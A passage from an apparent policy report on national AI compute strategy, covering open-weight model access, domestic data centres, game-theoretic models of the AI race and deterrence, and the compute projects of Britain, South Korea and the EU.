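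China has reasons to encourage or limit exports of its AI models. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping promised AI cooperation with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia on 17 July, the day after Kimi K3's release. Leicht had already asked whether Chinese developers would keep publishing their best work once other countries relied on it. Compliance Week argues that Beijing could add a check on the release of new models by making only small changes to its existing rules. It might do so if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese targets.

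A country can protect itself against these risks only for models that have already been released. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own lawful copies of model weights, and the machines to run them, because a download site may not always be available. If nobody published new weights, a stored model that is three months behind the leading models today would be fifteen months behind in a year.

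Woodward and Rogoyski compare open weights to strong encryption, whose export the United States restricted in the 1990s. The knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions. The comparison works for weights that are already public, since anyone can copy them, but it works less well for future models. A programmer could write encryption software from a published description, whereas reproducing a frontier model from a description also requires a very large number of chips.

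### What a domestic data centre fixes

Weights are of little use to a country without chips to run them. Kimi K3 takes up about 1,400 gigabytes even at four bits per weight, so it needs at least 18 H100s, which in practice means three standard servers with eight chips each. At Woodward and Rogoyski's prices, those 24 chips cost between $700,000 and $1.2 million, and they run one copy of the model, which can serve a limited number of people at once. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that national capacity for sensitive government work and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. A budget of $100 million would pay for the chips to run roughly 80 to 140 copies. Smaller models are cheaper to hold in reserve. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before.

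How much such a data centre helps depends on what has gone wrong.

| Problem | What domestic chips and stored open weights achieve |
|---|---|
| A foreign cloud service or undersea cable fails | Services continue |
| A foreign government withdraws a closed model | Services switch to the stored model, with some loss of quality |
| Developers stop publishing weights | The stored model works but falls further behind |
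| A supplier country stops chip exports | Existing chips work until they fail, but capacity cannot grow |
| A supplier stops repairs and software updates | The service gradually becomes less reliable and less secure |

The second row holds only if the data centre runs an open-weight model or one that the country owns. Some governments hope to host closed American models at home under contract. The June order also required a licence for transfers within a country, and it applied to foreign users wherever they were. A developer under such an order would have to end its support, and using the copy already in the data centre could break the licence. A defence ministry might use it anyway in an emergency, but a bank with an American branch probably would not.

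Building at home also leaves a country dependent on American technology. According to CNAS's index, as summarised by Woodward and Rogoyski, about 70% of national AI projects have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. CNAS concludes that a national data centre mostly shifts a country's dependence from one kind of American technology to another, such as from cloud services to chips. The Emirates accepted limits on their cooperation with China to get their data centre. The European Union, which relies on outside suppliers for over 80% of its technology, wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Nolan reports that the proposed EU rules would require only about a tenth of cloud contracts to meet a strong European sovereignty standard.

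A country still gains something by depending on foreign chips rather than foreign models, because a chip embargo does its damage much more slowly. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable within hours of Lutnick's letter. A country that lost access to new chips, as four Southeast Asian countries did in November, could keep running its existing chips for perhaps three years or more. That is enough time to negotiate, find another supplier or wait for a change of government.

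The delay lasts only if someone can keep the machines working. At the failure rate of Meta's largest training run, a centre with 1,000 chips would have an unexpected interruption every two days. Running a finished model is easier than training one, and a restart solves many faults, but others require replacement parts. A government that wants to keep its data centre running during an embargo therefore has to buy spares in advance and employ its own technicians, which few published plans mention. It also has to practise switching its services to the stored model before an embargo forces it to.

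### The comparison with GPS

Europe has faced a similar choice before, over satellite navigation. The US military deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars. They conclude that even allies will build duplicates if access could be denied, because no assurance is ever fully credible. They expect the problem to be worse with AI, because private companies own the models and have duties to shareholders as well as to their government.

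Importers also have some protection that GPS users never had, because AI developers earn a growing share of their income abroad and will lobby to keep selling. GPS is free, so Washington would lose no revenue by switching it off. The government overruled the developers in June, but they got the controls lifted in less than three weeks.

Europe's Galileo satellites are a better precedent for having a fallback than for building a frontier model. Most phones combine Galileo and GPS signals to get more accurate positions, so Europe benefits from Galileo even if GPS always stays available. But a national model that trails the best American one is useful mainly when the American one is unavailable or too risky to use.

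The costs also follow a different pattern. Galileo began service in 2016, well over a decade after Europe committed to it. Europe could take that long because a receiver needs much the same signal today as it did when Europe made that commitment. Europe has to maintain Galileo and replace its satellites, but it does not have to build a system several times larger every year to keep up with GPS.

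## How rivalry between states changes the calculation

Europe built its Galileo satellite navigation system in case it lost access to an ally's. Governments that regard each other as enemies have a stronger motive to spend on AI, because the first to build far more capable AI might use it to dominate the rest. People who call for more computing power often cite rivalry in general, but a government can have three different aims, and each needs a different amount and kind of compute.

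One aim is a decisive lead, meaning AI so far ahead that rivals can no longer resist the state that has it. This requires frontier training and all the experiments behind it, and the scale needed depends on how much rivals spend.

A more modest aim is to stop a rival from getting such a lead. Staying close behind would be enough. An ally's lead, controls on chip exports or an agreement to stop might also be enough, and some of these options need no compute.

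A government may also simply want to protect its hospitals, power grid and armed forces from attackers who use AI. The compute required depends mostly on how many systems the government has. Suppose they run on 500 million lines of software, at ten tokens a line, and it wants a model with 70 billion parameters to read all of it a hundred times in search of flaws. At 35% utilisation, about 80 H100s could do this in a month. Agents that also test each suspected flaw might need a hundred times as much compute, or about 8,000 chips, still less than 1% of Colossus 2. The government also needs a good model, but it can buy or download one.

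### How much extra effort changes the outcome

Economists often describe a contest between two sides with a simple formula, in which x is a state's effort and y is its rival's:

chance of leading = xʳ ÷ (xʳ + yʳ)

The exponent r measures how strongly relative effort decides the outcome. If r = 1, the contest works like a lottery in which each unit of effort is one ticket. If r is higher, the side that makes more effort has a chance of winning that is greater than its share of the total effort. Nobody has measured r for AI, so the numbers below are only illustrative. The rival's effort is 100 throughout.

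| State's effort | Chance of leading if r = 1 | Chance of leading if r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.0008% |
| 4 | 3.8% | 0.0064% |
| 90 | 47% | 42% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |

The return on extra effort is the change in that chance multiplied by what leading is worth, so even an enormous prize justifies more compute only if the compute raises the chance of winning it by enough. If the rival's 100 units cost $500 billion, a state with 2 units would have to spend another $10 billion to double its effort. If r = 1, doubling raises its chance by 1.9 percentage points, so the money is well spent if leading is worth more than about $530 billion. If r = 3, leading would have to be worth more than about $180 trillion, well above the world's annual output.

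A high exponent r makes the contest hopeless for a small state and also makes it hard for a large one to leave. Going from 90 units to 100 raises the chance of leading by 2.6 points if r = 1 and by 7.8 points if r = 3. But if the rival raises its spending in the same proportion, both states spend more and their chances don't change.

Compute is only one part of a state's effort. By Epoch AI's count, the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. If compute were the only part, China's chance of leading would be 12% with r = 1 and 0.3% with r = 3. Yet the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the frontier, so skill and good methods must make up for much of the difference. How much a three-month lead matters depends on how fast AI starts to improve itself.

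Economists have also modelled the race to general AI as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research but only the winner gets the prize. Each team tries to maximise its chance of winning without expecting to lose money. A single number then decides who takes part:

competition coefficient = (maximum chance of success × prize ÷ unit cost of effort) − difficulty of the research

Only the team with the highest coefficient invests. Suppose the prize is worth 100, effort costs 1 per unit and the difficulty is 10. A team whose chance of success is at most 80% has a coefficient of 70 and spends 70. A team whose chance is at most 50% has a coefficient of 40 and does better not to invest.

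In practice, several companies and two large states are competing, so some of the assumptions must be wrong. If the leading team maximises profit instead of its chance of winning, it spends less and leaves room for a weaker team. A second prize, such as the revenue from useful AI that falls short of general AI, also makes investment more attractive. And a frightened government may not care whether it breaks even. The analysis recommends taxing dangerous general AI heavily and using public procurement to steer research towards safer systems. Both are easier within one country than between rival states, since neither state can tax the other.

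### When safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can get ahead by taking fewer precautions as well as by being more capable. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. This AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster in which everyone loses. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

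Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is. A team that lowers its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and each extra win is worth s × e. But it also runs more risk whenever it would have won anyway, which with n teams is one time in n. The two effects balance at:

s = µ ÷ (e × n)

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build advanced AI first, each of which can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. When no team knows its own capability or its rivals', each chooses a safety level of µ/(ne), capped at 1, which is full safety. Here n is the number of teams, µ is how much capability matters relative to skimping on safety, and e is enmity, which runs from 0 if a team doesn't mind a rival winning to 1 if it considers that as bad as a disaster. With µ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, two teams choose full safety. With both at 1, two teams choose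 a safety level of 50% and three choose 33%, so a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. A middle power that starts its own frontier project could therefore make the race more dangerous for everyone, including itself. Joining an existing project would avoid adding another team.

The model also provides an argument for maximising. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, so a country that is far ahead can be careful and still win. This supports maximising only if buying more compute widens the lead. The model can't show whether it does, because it assigns capability by chance and leaves out how a rival responds to spending. It also gives the teams no way to agree to stop.

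*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines how much such an agreement could achieve. In its scenario, three laboratories choose how much of their compute to use for making AI more capable. Each wants to arrive first but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. They take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that served their joint interests would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4%. Requiring every laboratory to devote a quarter of its compute to safety, without limiting speed, would cut that chance only to 54%.

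Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and treats the 75% as the upper end of a range. The comparison between policies is more useful than the percentages. If one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals only partly match the slowdown, and the industry gets much less safety than it would from a rule that binds everyone. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so in the model the companies race as before.

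*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a related conclusion from a model of two firms, each of which can develop AI at any speed from zero to a maximum, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Both firms may race at full speed even if safety knowledge advances almost that fast. A government can impose a limit on domestic firms, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that such a race is hard to regulate beyond a state's own borders.

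### Whether racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept the assumptions behind an American race to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work), but argue that they are reasons not to race. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack it before it was finished. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be a mortal danger to its owner if the owner lost control of it. Whoever did control it would have enough power to end democracy at home.

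On this view, rival states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability q, the expected payoff is 10q for holding back and 2q + (1 − q) for racing, so a state should hold back whenever q is above 1/9. Inspectors would not have to be very reliable to provide that much confidence.

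The result depends heavily on how much a state expects to gain by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it were worth 12, the state would race whatever its rival did, as in a prisoner's dilemma. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, an American government that sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% risk that China will build one if America doesn't, would choose to build. Officials who reason this way could accept a double-digit risk of catastrophe.

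Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, identify when each game applies. In their model, two states can each pause, or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. If they consider a catastrophe costly enough, both pause whatever the other does. If they are nearly equal and fear each other's victory more than a catastrophe, both race. Between these cases, they may face the trust dilemma, or the leader may pause while the laggard tries to overtake. Confidence that superintelligence is possible makes racing more likely. The year's mathematical breakthroughs may therefore have made a pause harder to reach, although Roussel and colleagues also find growing concern about losing control.

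Verification is harder than Katzke and Futerman suggest. They argue that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, visible to satellites, and that inspectors could tell it apart from civilian AI. But the companies closest to the frontier use the same chips for research and to serve customers. As Gan notes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". Satellite images can show the buildings but not what the chips inside are doing, so inspectors would need access to the machines or to the operator's records. That access could expose military or commercial secrets, and Katzke and Futerman identify this conflict between inspection and secrecy as a main reason arms control is rare.

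Information about rivals can also make a race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% once the teams know each other's capabilities, because teams that know the race is close have more reason to neglect safety. An agreement to stop requires evidence that states are complying, and it would be safer if inspectors could provide this without revealing who is ahead.

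### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose preventing a race by threatening sabotage, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival bidding for dominance through AI would sabotage the rival's project, starting with cyberattacks and escalating if necessary. Knowing this, no state would make such a bid. Hendrycks and his colleagues most want to deter AI research that runs without people, because it could quickly produce superintelligence, which people might be unable to control.

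The proposal assumes that governments will notice such a project in time, that they can damage it, and that the threat will not itself start a war. Critics have challenged each assumption, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to them:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Autonomous research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a response | Most projections say months to years, and states could agree on earlier warning signs |
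| A state loses its project whether it gives in or suffers an attack, so it may as well continue | Hardening the project against attack would slow it down, and doing so would reveal its intentions |
| Poor intelligence could lead to a mistaken attack | This danger exists in any race, and talks and inspections would reduce it |
| There is no precise line that triggers an attack | Deterrence can work with some ambiguity, as it does for cyberattacks on power grids |

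The reply about a precise line is weaker now than in 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish fully autonomous AI research from research in which AI assists people, but laboratories can move from one to the other gradually, without visible changes to their buildings. METR has attributed most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI's help. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge from outside how much the research still depends on people.

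Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal also conflicts with ordinary security, because they want data centres to remain vulnerable to sabotage, while a government that owns a frontier model needs strong defences against theft. A rival could easily mistake those defences for preparation to race. If the threat of sabotage is credible, though, it lowers the value of a huge research cluster, because the owner may lose it just as it starts to produce useful results.

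### What the United States and China are building

American companies are doing most of the build-out in the United States. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, which puts private AI investment in 2025 at almost $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The Chinese figure leaves out much of the money that the state directs. Washington contributes mainly by speeding up permits for data centres and controlling chip exports to China. The permits help American companies to lead, and the export controls slow China without requiring any computing power.

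The spending would be hard to reverse even if the government changed its policy. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Anthropic alone signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of which run for years. Investors who financed those contracts expect fast progress.

China's government plays a larger part in building data centres. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AGI Race* cites a June 2025 count of more than 250 state-backed AI data centres. But Beijing's main AI policy is about using AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government, and it sets no date for AGI. China's current five-year plan puts AI-powered robotics at the centre of industrial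 policy. In 2024 China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots, according to figures Brookings cites.

People who think China is racing to AGI cite its companies as evidence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. DeepSeek says that AGI is its goal, and Moonshot keeps building large general models such as Kimi K3. Official documents are less informative than they seem, because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean existing kinds of general-purpose AI.

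The evidence is consistent with the Chinese state mainly paying for adoption while Chinese companies pursue general AI, largely with their own money. Beijing could change course quickly, because the agents in the AI Plus plan run on general models and China's AI computing capacity nearly tripled in the year to June 2026. The emphasis on applications therefore gives American planners little reassurance. That emphasis does matter for negotiations, since a government that mostly wants working robots and better hospitals would lose less from a limit on frontier training.

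An American race could also convince Beijing that AGI is worth racing for. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both governments to discuss slower development at an AI dialogue planned for September. If neither government knows the other's intentions, talks could lead each to think the other more likely to hold back, even without a treaty.

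### What smaller states should do

A small ally of the United States cannot lead by itself, but it might affect which large power does. Suppose the United States has 100 units of effort, China has 90 and r = 3. An ally that adds 2 units to the American effort raises America's chance of leading from 57.8% to 59.3%. If the ally spent those 2 units competing alone against a rival with 100, it would have a 0.0008% chance. If China had only 14 units, roughly its share by compute, the ally's contribution would change the American chance by less than 0.02 points. The contribution is therefore useful only in a close race, and the ally would have no guarantee of a share in the benefits.

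Such an ally can usually offer exports that are harder to replace than a few more chips. Brookings lists lithography machines, high-bandwidth memory, wafers and optics among the European, Japanese and South Korean exports that the American industry needs. In return, the ally can ask for assured access to the best models. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that a country may be able to use this leverage only once, because the other side will then look for new suppliers. The ally therefore does better to agree on access before a crisis, and to spend its own computing budget on public services and defence.

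A hostile neighbour poses a more immediate problem, because it can attack data centres physically as well as through the network. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) cites Iran's use of drones against data centres and includes electricity and water among the resources that an enemy could target. One large national cluster would be hard to hide. Several small sites, each able to run the most important services, would be somewhat less efficient but more likely to survive an attack.

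Such a state should also keep some capacity abroad, even though this makes it more dependent on allies. Estonia stores copies of important government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg with protection similar to an embassy's. Ukraine changed its law days before the Russian invasion of 2022 to let the government move data to foreign clouds. Keeping everything at home is riskier for a country that expects missile attacks than for one that fears only an export ban.

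For a non-aligned power, the main risk is having to choose a side. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. One of them, Kazakhstan, had also signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led group for secure AI supply chains. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that called Pax Silica incompatible with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

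A country that wants to avoid depending on either the United States or China gains little from building a frontier model, which would need American chips and so make it more dependent on the United States. It does better with software that can switch between American and Chinese models, and enough chips to run an open-weight model if both countries cut it off. A large market also helps, because a supplier that cuts off hundreds of millions of customers loses revenue to its rival. A country such as India can therefore bargain without matching anyone's computing power.

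### If governments limit frontier training

All these plans could change if governments limit the training of frontier models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes principles for American law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier in general.

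The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The shorter voluntary wait fits Gan's finding about restraint by a single laboratory, since a company that waits alone risks falling behind its competitors.

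Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making superintelligence very safe would take many years of slower development, and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that. Lifland wants the United States to pause as soon as possible to show that it is serious, and then negotiate with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Both accept that a purely American limit can last only as long as the American lead. The best Chinese open-weight model is about 90 days behind, so a 90-day wait that did not bind China would use up about all of that gap.

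What a limit does to a large data centre depends on what it restricts.

| What the limit restricts | Likely effect on a large data centre |
|---|---|
| How soon a new model can help with research | Little, since the chips can do other work during the wait |
| The size of a training run | The chips can serve customers or train smaller models |
| The share of compute that goes to making AI more capable | More compute is left for customers and safety research |
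| The total number of chips | The owner may have to switch some off |

Most proposals would leave the chips usable. But if many owners switched to serving customers at the same time, prices would fall, which would hurt a state that had bought a cluster for frontier training and help one that rents computing power for specific uses. Some sites could also be hard to convert. Gan cites Anthropic's warning to investors that it may be left with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

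A slower race costs an early buyer money even if every chip stays usable. At the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues used, hardware keeps about 60% of its value after 18 months, the length of Gan's unrestrained race, but only about 15% after 69 months, the length of the coordinated one. The prospect of a limit is therefore another reason to order the chips last.

A large cluster may still be useful in negotiations, because a state can offer to give it up. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3, broadly in line with their existing fleets. The United States helped persuade the others by offering to scrap most of the large building programme it had under way. It put two of the unfinished hulls to better use as the aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*.

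The United States could bargain this way because its ships would have changed the balance of power, and China could do the same today with a frontier programme. A state with 2 units against a rival's 100 has little to offer, since its promise to stop would hardly change anyone's chances. No government has agreed to set quotas based on the chips each country already has, as the naval treaty did with ships, though a smaller state might hope for such a rule. A quota for frontier training would also be of little use to a country that could not afford to fill it.

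## Options between the two: running models at home, national models and shared projects

A country that cannot reach the frontier alone has options beyond specific uses such as weather forecasting and translation. It can run other developers' general models on its own chips, train a national model that trails the leading ones, build a frontier model with other countries, or negotiate safer terms for the models it imports. These options cost from tens of millions to tens of billions of dollars.

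### Sizing a national inference service

A ministry that wants to run models at home can estimate the number of chips from the work it expects:

chips = tokens per second in the busiest hour ÷ (tokens per second from one chip × highest planned utilisation)

Suppose 500,000 public employees each send 20 requests a day to an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, and each answer takes 1,000 tokens. That is 10 billion tokens a day. If a fifth of the requests arrive in the busiest hour, the service must produce about 560,000 tokens a second. An H100 chip that produces 13,000 tokens a second with an 8-billion-parameter model produces about 1,500 with this one, so 370 chips would just meet that demand. Keeping queues short by planning for at most 70% utilisation raises the number to 530. At Woodward and Rogoyski's prices, those chips cost $16 million to $27 million.

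The answer changes a lot with the kind of service:

| Change to the service | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| None | 530 |
| An 8-billion-parameter model instead | 60 |
| A 5,000-token document attached to every request | 1,900 |
| A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens per request | 5,300 |

The third row assumes that a chip reads about 2,900 tokens a second, twice as many as it writes, because it can process a whole document at once. Adding a backup site would double every figure. Chips for the reasoning service would cost $160 million to $265 million for one site, so Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars looks realistic. A pilot could replace most of the guesses with measured figures within a few months.

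### Britain's twentyfold target

Britain's public AI machines have enough chips for the largest service in the table, but the government built them for research. Isambard-AI in Bristol, which draws about 5 megawatts, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Dawn in Cambridge has 1,024 Intel chips. A minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives these numbers and shows no change between July 2025 and April 2026. In July 2024, only about 400 Intel chips were available, and only to early users.

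Together the machines form the AI Research Resource, which gives researchers, small companies and start-ups free computing time, according to DSIT (2026), Britain's technology ministry. That suits a team testing a medical model better than a hospital that needs one running every day. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* puts spending on the two machines at about £350 million by 2030, or roughly $73,000 per chip. Woodward and Rogoyski give a purchase price of $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, so a ministry that budgets only for chips will run short.

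The UK government has promised up to £2 billion for public computing by 2030, including over £1 billion to make the Research Resource at least twenty times larger. Its target is 420 "AI exaFLOPS". An unofficial map, *UK public-sector AI compute*, lists Isambard-AI at 21 and Dawn at 1. Since 420 is exactly twenty times 21, the government seems to have set the target by multiplying Britain's existing capacity rather than by estimating future need.

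An AI exaFLOPS is also less than it sounds, because it counts quicker, less precise arithmetic. Isambard-AI's 21 AI exaFLOPS work out at almost 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, about four times the H100 figure used so far. The 2030 target is equivalent to about 109,000 H100s, a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now. That would cost $3.6 billion at Colossus 2's prices. If hardware keeps improving by a factor of 1.3 a year, it will cost about $1.6 billion in three years, not far above the £1 billion ($1.35 billion) set aside. Britain can therefore come close to its target if it buys late.

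In June 2026 the UK government announced an AI Hardware Plan worth a further £1.1 billion. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* reports that the plan includes a £750 million supercomputer with several kinds of chip, due in 2030. The university, which hosts the Isambard-AI supercomputer, cited the withdrawal of Claude Fable as a reason for such spending, arguing that with rented AI "someone else holds the off switch".

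The British firms that lost Fable needed spare chips, a stored model and staff who had practised switching to it. A research machine that opens in 2030 would not have helped them. A tenth of Isambard-AI would be enough for the basic service above. The government could also reserve space in private data centres, since its *UK Compute Roadmap* counted £44 billion of private investment in them in the year to July 2025. But contracts with American owners would have to cover what happens if the US government intervenes. Britain's Sovereign AI Unit has a different job, investing in British AI companies.

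### South Korea's contest

South Korea wants its own models as well as the machines to run them. In June 2025 its government began a contest to develop a Korean model that performs at least 95% as well as the world's leading models, as Nam reports in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026). The government chose five teams and planned to eliminate all but two.

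The telephone company SK Telecom first entered A.X K1, a mixture-of-experts model with 519 billion parameters. It uses 33 billion of them for any one token, and CNAS reports that SK Telecom trained it on about 10 trillion tokens:

6 × 33 × 10⁹ × 10¹³ ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

SK Telecom's training run used about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fiftieth of 10²⁶, and the gap with a 2026 frontier run is likely to be wider. The company used between 1,024 and 1,536 H200 chips, which have the H100's peak speed and more memory, for about 73 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the run cost $4 million to $5 million. Moonshot's Kimi K2 needed just one and a half times as much computation, so chips were not the main reason Korean developers trailed the best Chinese ones.

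SK Telecom's next model, A.X K2, has 688 billion parameters and came first in the second round in August 2026. The Korean news report *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026) gives the scores:

| Team | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
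| Motif Technologies | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif had the best benchmark results, but users liked its model least and it was eliminated. The model ranked tenth in the world on one widely used index, higher than any other from outside the United States and China, according to Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. Choosing the more usable models makes sense for public services, but it fits poorly with a target of 95% of frontier performance.

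By then officials doubted the target anyway, because Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April, had convinced them that the competition had changed. In October they announced a separate frontier project, starting in 2027. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that the state plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in return for shares, and that companies must match it. About 3.9 trillion won would provide 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and the rest would buy training data. That is about $290,000 per chip, three and a half times the cost of Colossus 2's GB200s including their building, so the budget presumably includes several years of operation.

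Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister in charge, explained the change in 안's interview report *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (2026). He argued that supplying 1,000 chips per team could not keep Korea close to frontier models, and the arithmetic supports this. A thousand of the B200 chips that the teams now use, running at 35% utilisation for six months, would complete about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a seventh of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. If a Vera Rubin chip does the work of five H100s, 10,000 of them could finish the 10²⁶ FLOP run in about two months.

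Ryu considers matching American companies unrealistic and aims for the level of the best Chinese open models. Even that is ambitious. If the state and its partners spent their whole $7 billion on compute in one year, they would still be about eleven months behind OpenAI, according to the earlier formula for a smaller spender. The best Chinese open model is three months behind the frontier, so Korean engineers would have to do much better than the formula predicts.

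The original contest continues, with two finalists due in February. They can join the frontier project or use 1,000 chips each to adapt their models to particular industries. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), the management professor Lee Seong-yeob asks why anyone would use a weaker national model if the frontier project succeeds. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, answers that industry also needs cheaper, faster and more specialised models. That is true, but companies can meet that need by adapting a foreign open-weight model.

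South Korea's parliament passed the science ministry's 2027 budget on 2 December. 김 (2026), in *AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은*, puts the country's AI spending at a record 9.4 trillion won. The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026) reports that the first services built on the domestic models will open on 15 December. The number of people who keep using these services will be better evidence of how useful the models are than more benchmark scores.

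### Seven gigafactories

The European Union is pooling money for buildings and chips before it has agreed on a joint model. Brookings reports that on 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven gigafactories, two more than it had planned. The EU and national governments would contribute up to €10 billion and hope to attract at least €20 billion of private money. The public contribution is half the €20 billion the EU first announced for gigafactories in 2025. Brookings expects the first site to open around mid-2028.

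The full €30 billion is about $35 billion, roughly the cost of Colossus 2. Divided equally among the seven sites, it gives each $5 billion, enough to buy 60,000 GB200s at Colossus 2's prices. To reach the promised 100,000 chips per site, Europe would need cheaper chips, fewer sites or more money. At today's prices, the seven sites together would have about as much computing power as Colossus 2. Better hardware might add two-thirds to that by 2028, when Meta's Hyperion alone should have about twice as much as the seven sites combined.

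Training one model across seven sites is also harder. For a model with a trillion parameters, the chips exchange about two terabytes of results after every training step, which takes 40 seconds over a 400-gigabit link. If a step takes ten seconds, the chips will spend most of their time waiting. Each site can instead work alone for hundreds of steps before the sites exchange results, which removes most of the wait, but the model learns a little less from each step. France's national computing agency and the University of Bristol are working together on such methods, which also let each country keep its data at home.

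### What pooling gains and what delay costs

An essay on the OECD's AI site, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Training a model costs the same however many countries want to use it, so ten partners could each pay a tenth and then run their own copies at home. The essay adds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the available talent, because it includes people who left other countries for American laboratories.

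The formula for a smaller spender shows how much pooling is worth. It also shows how a slow start uses up the gain, because the leaders' spending on training grows 2.4-fold a year while the partners' budget stays the same:

delay that cancels the gain, in years = log(number of equal partners) ÷ log(2.4)

| Equal partners | Months closer to the frontier than one partner alone | Delay that cancels the gain |
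|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 to 10 months |
| 5 | 9 | 22 months |
| 10 | 13 | 32 months |

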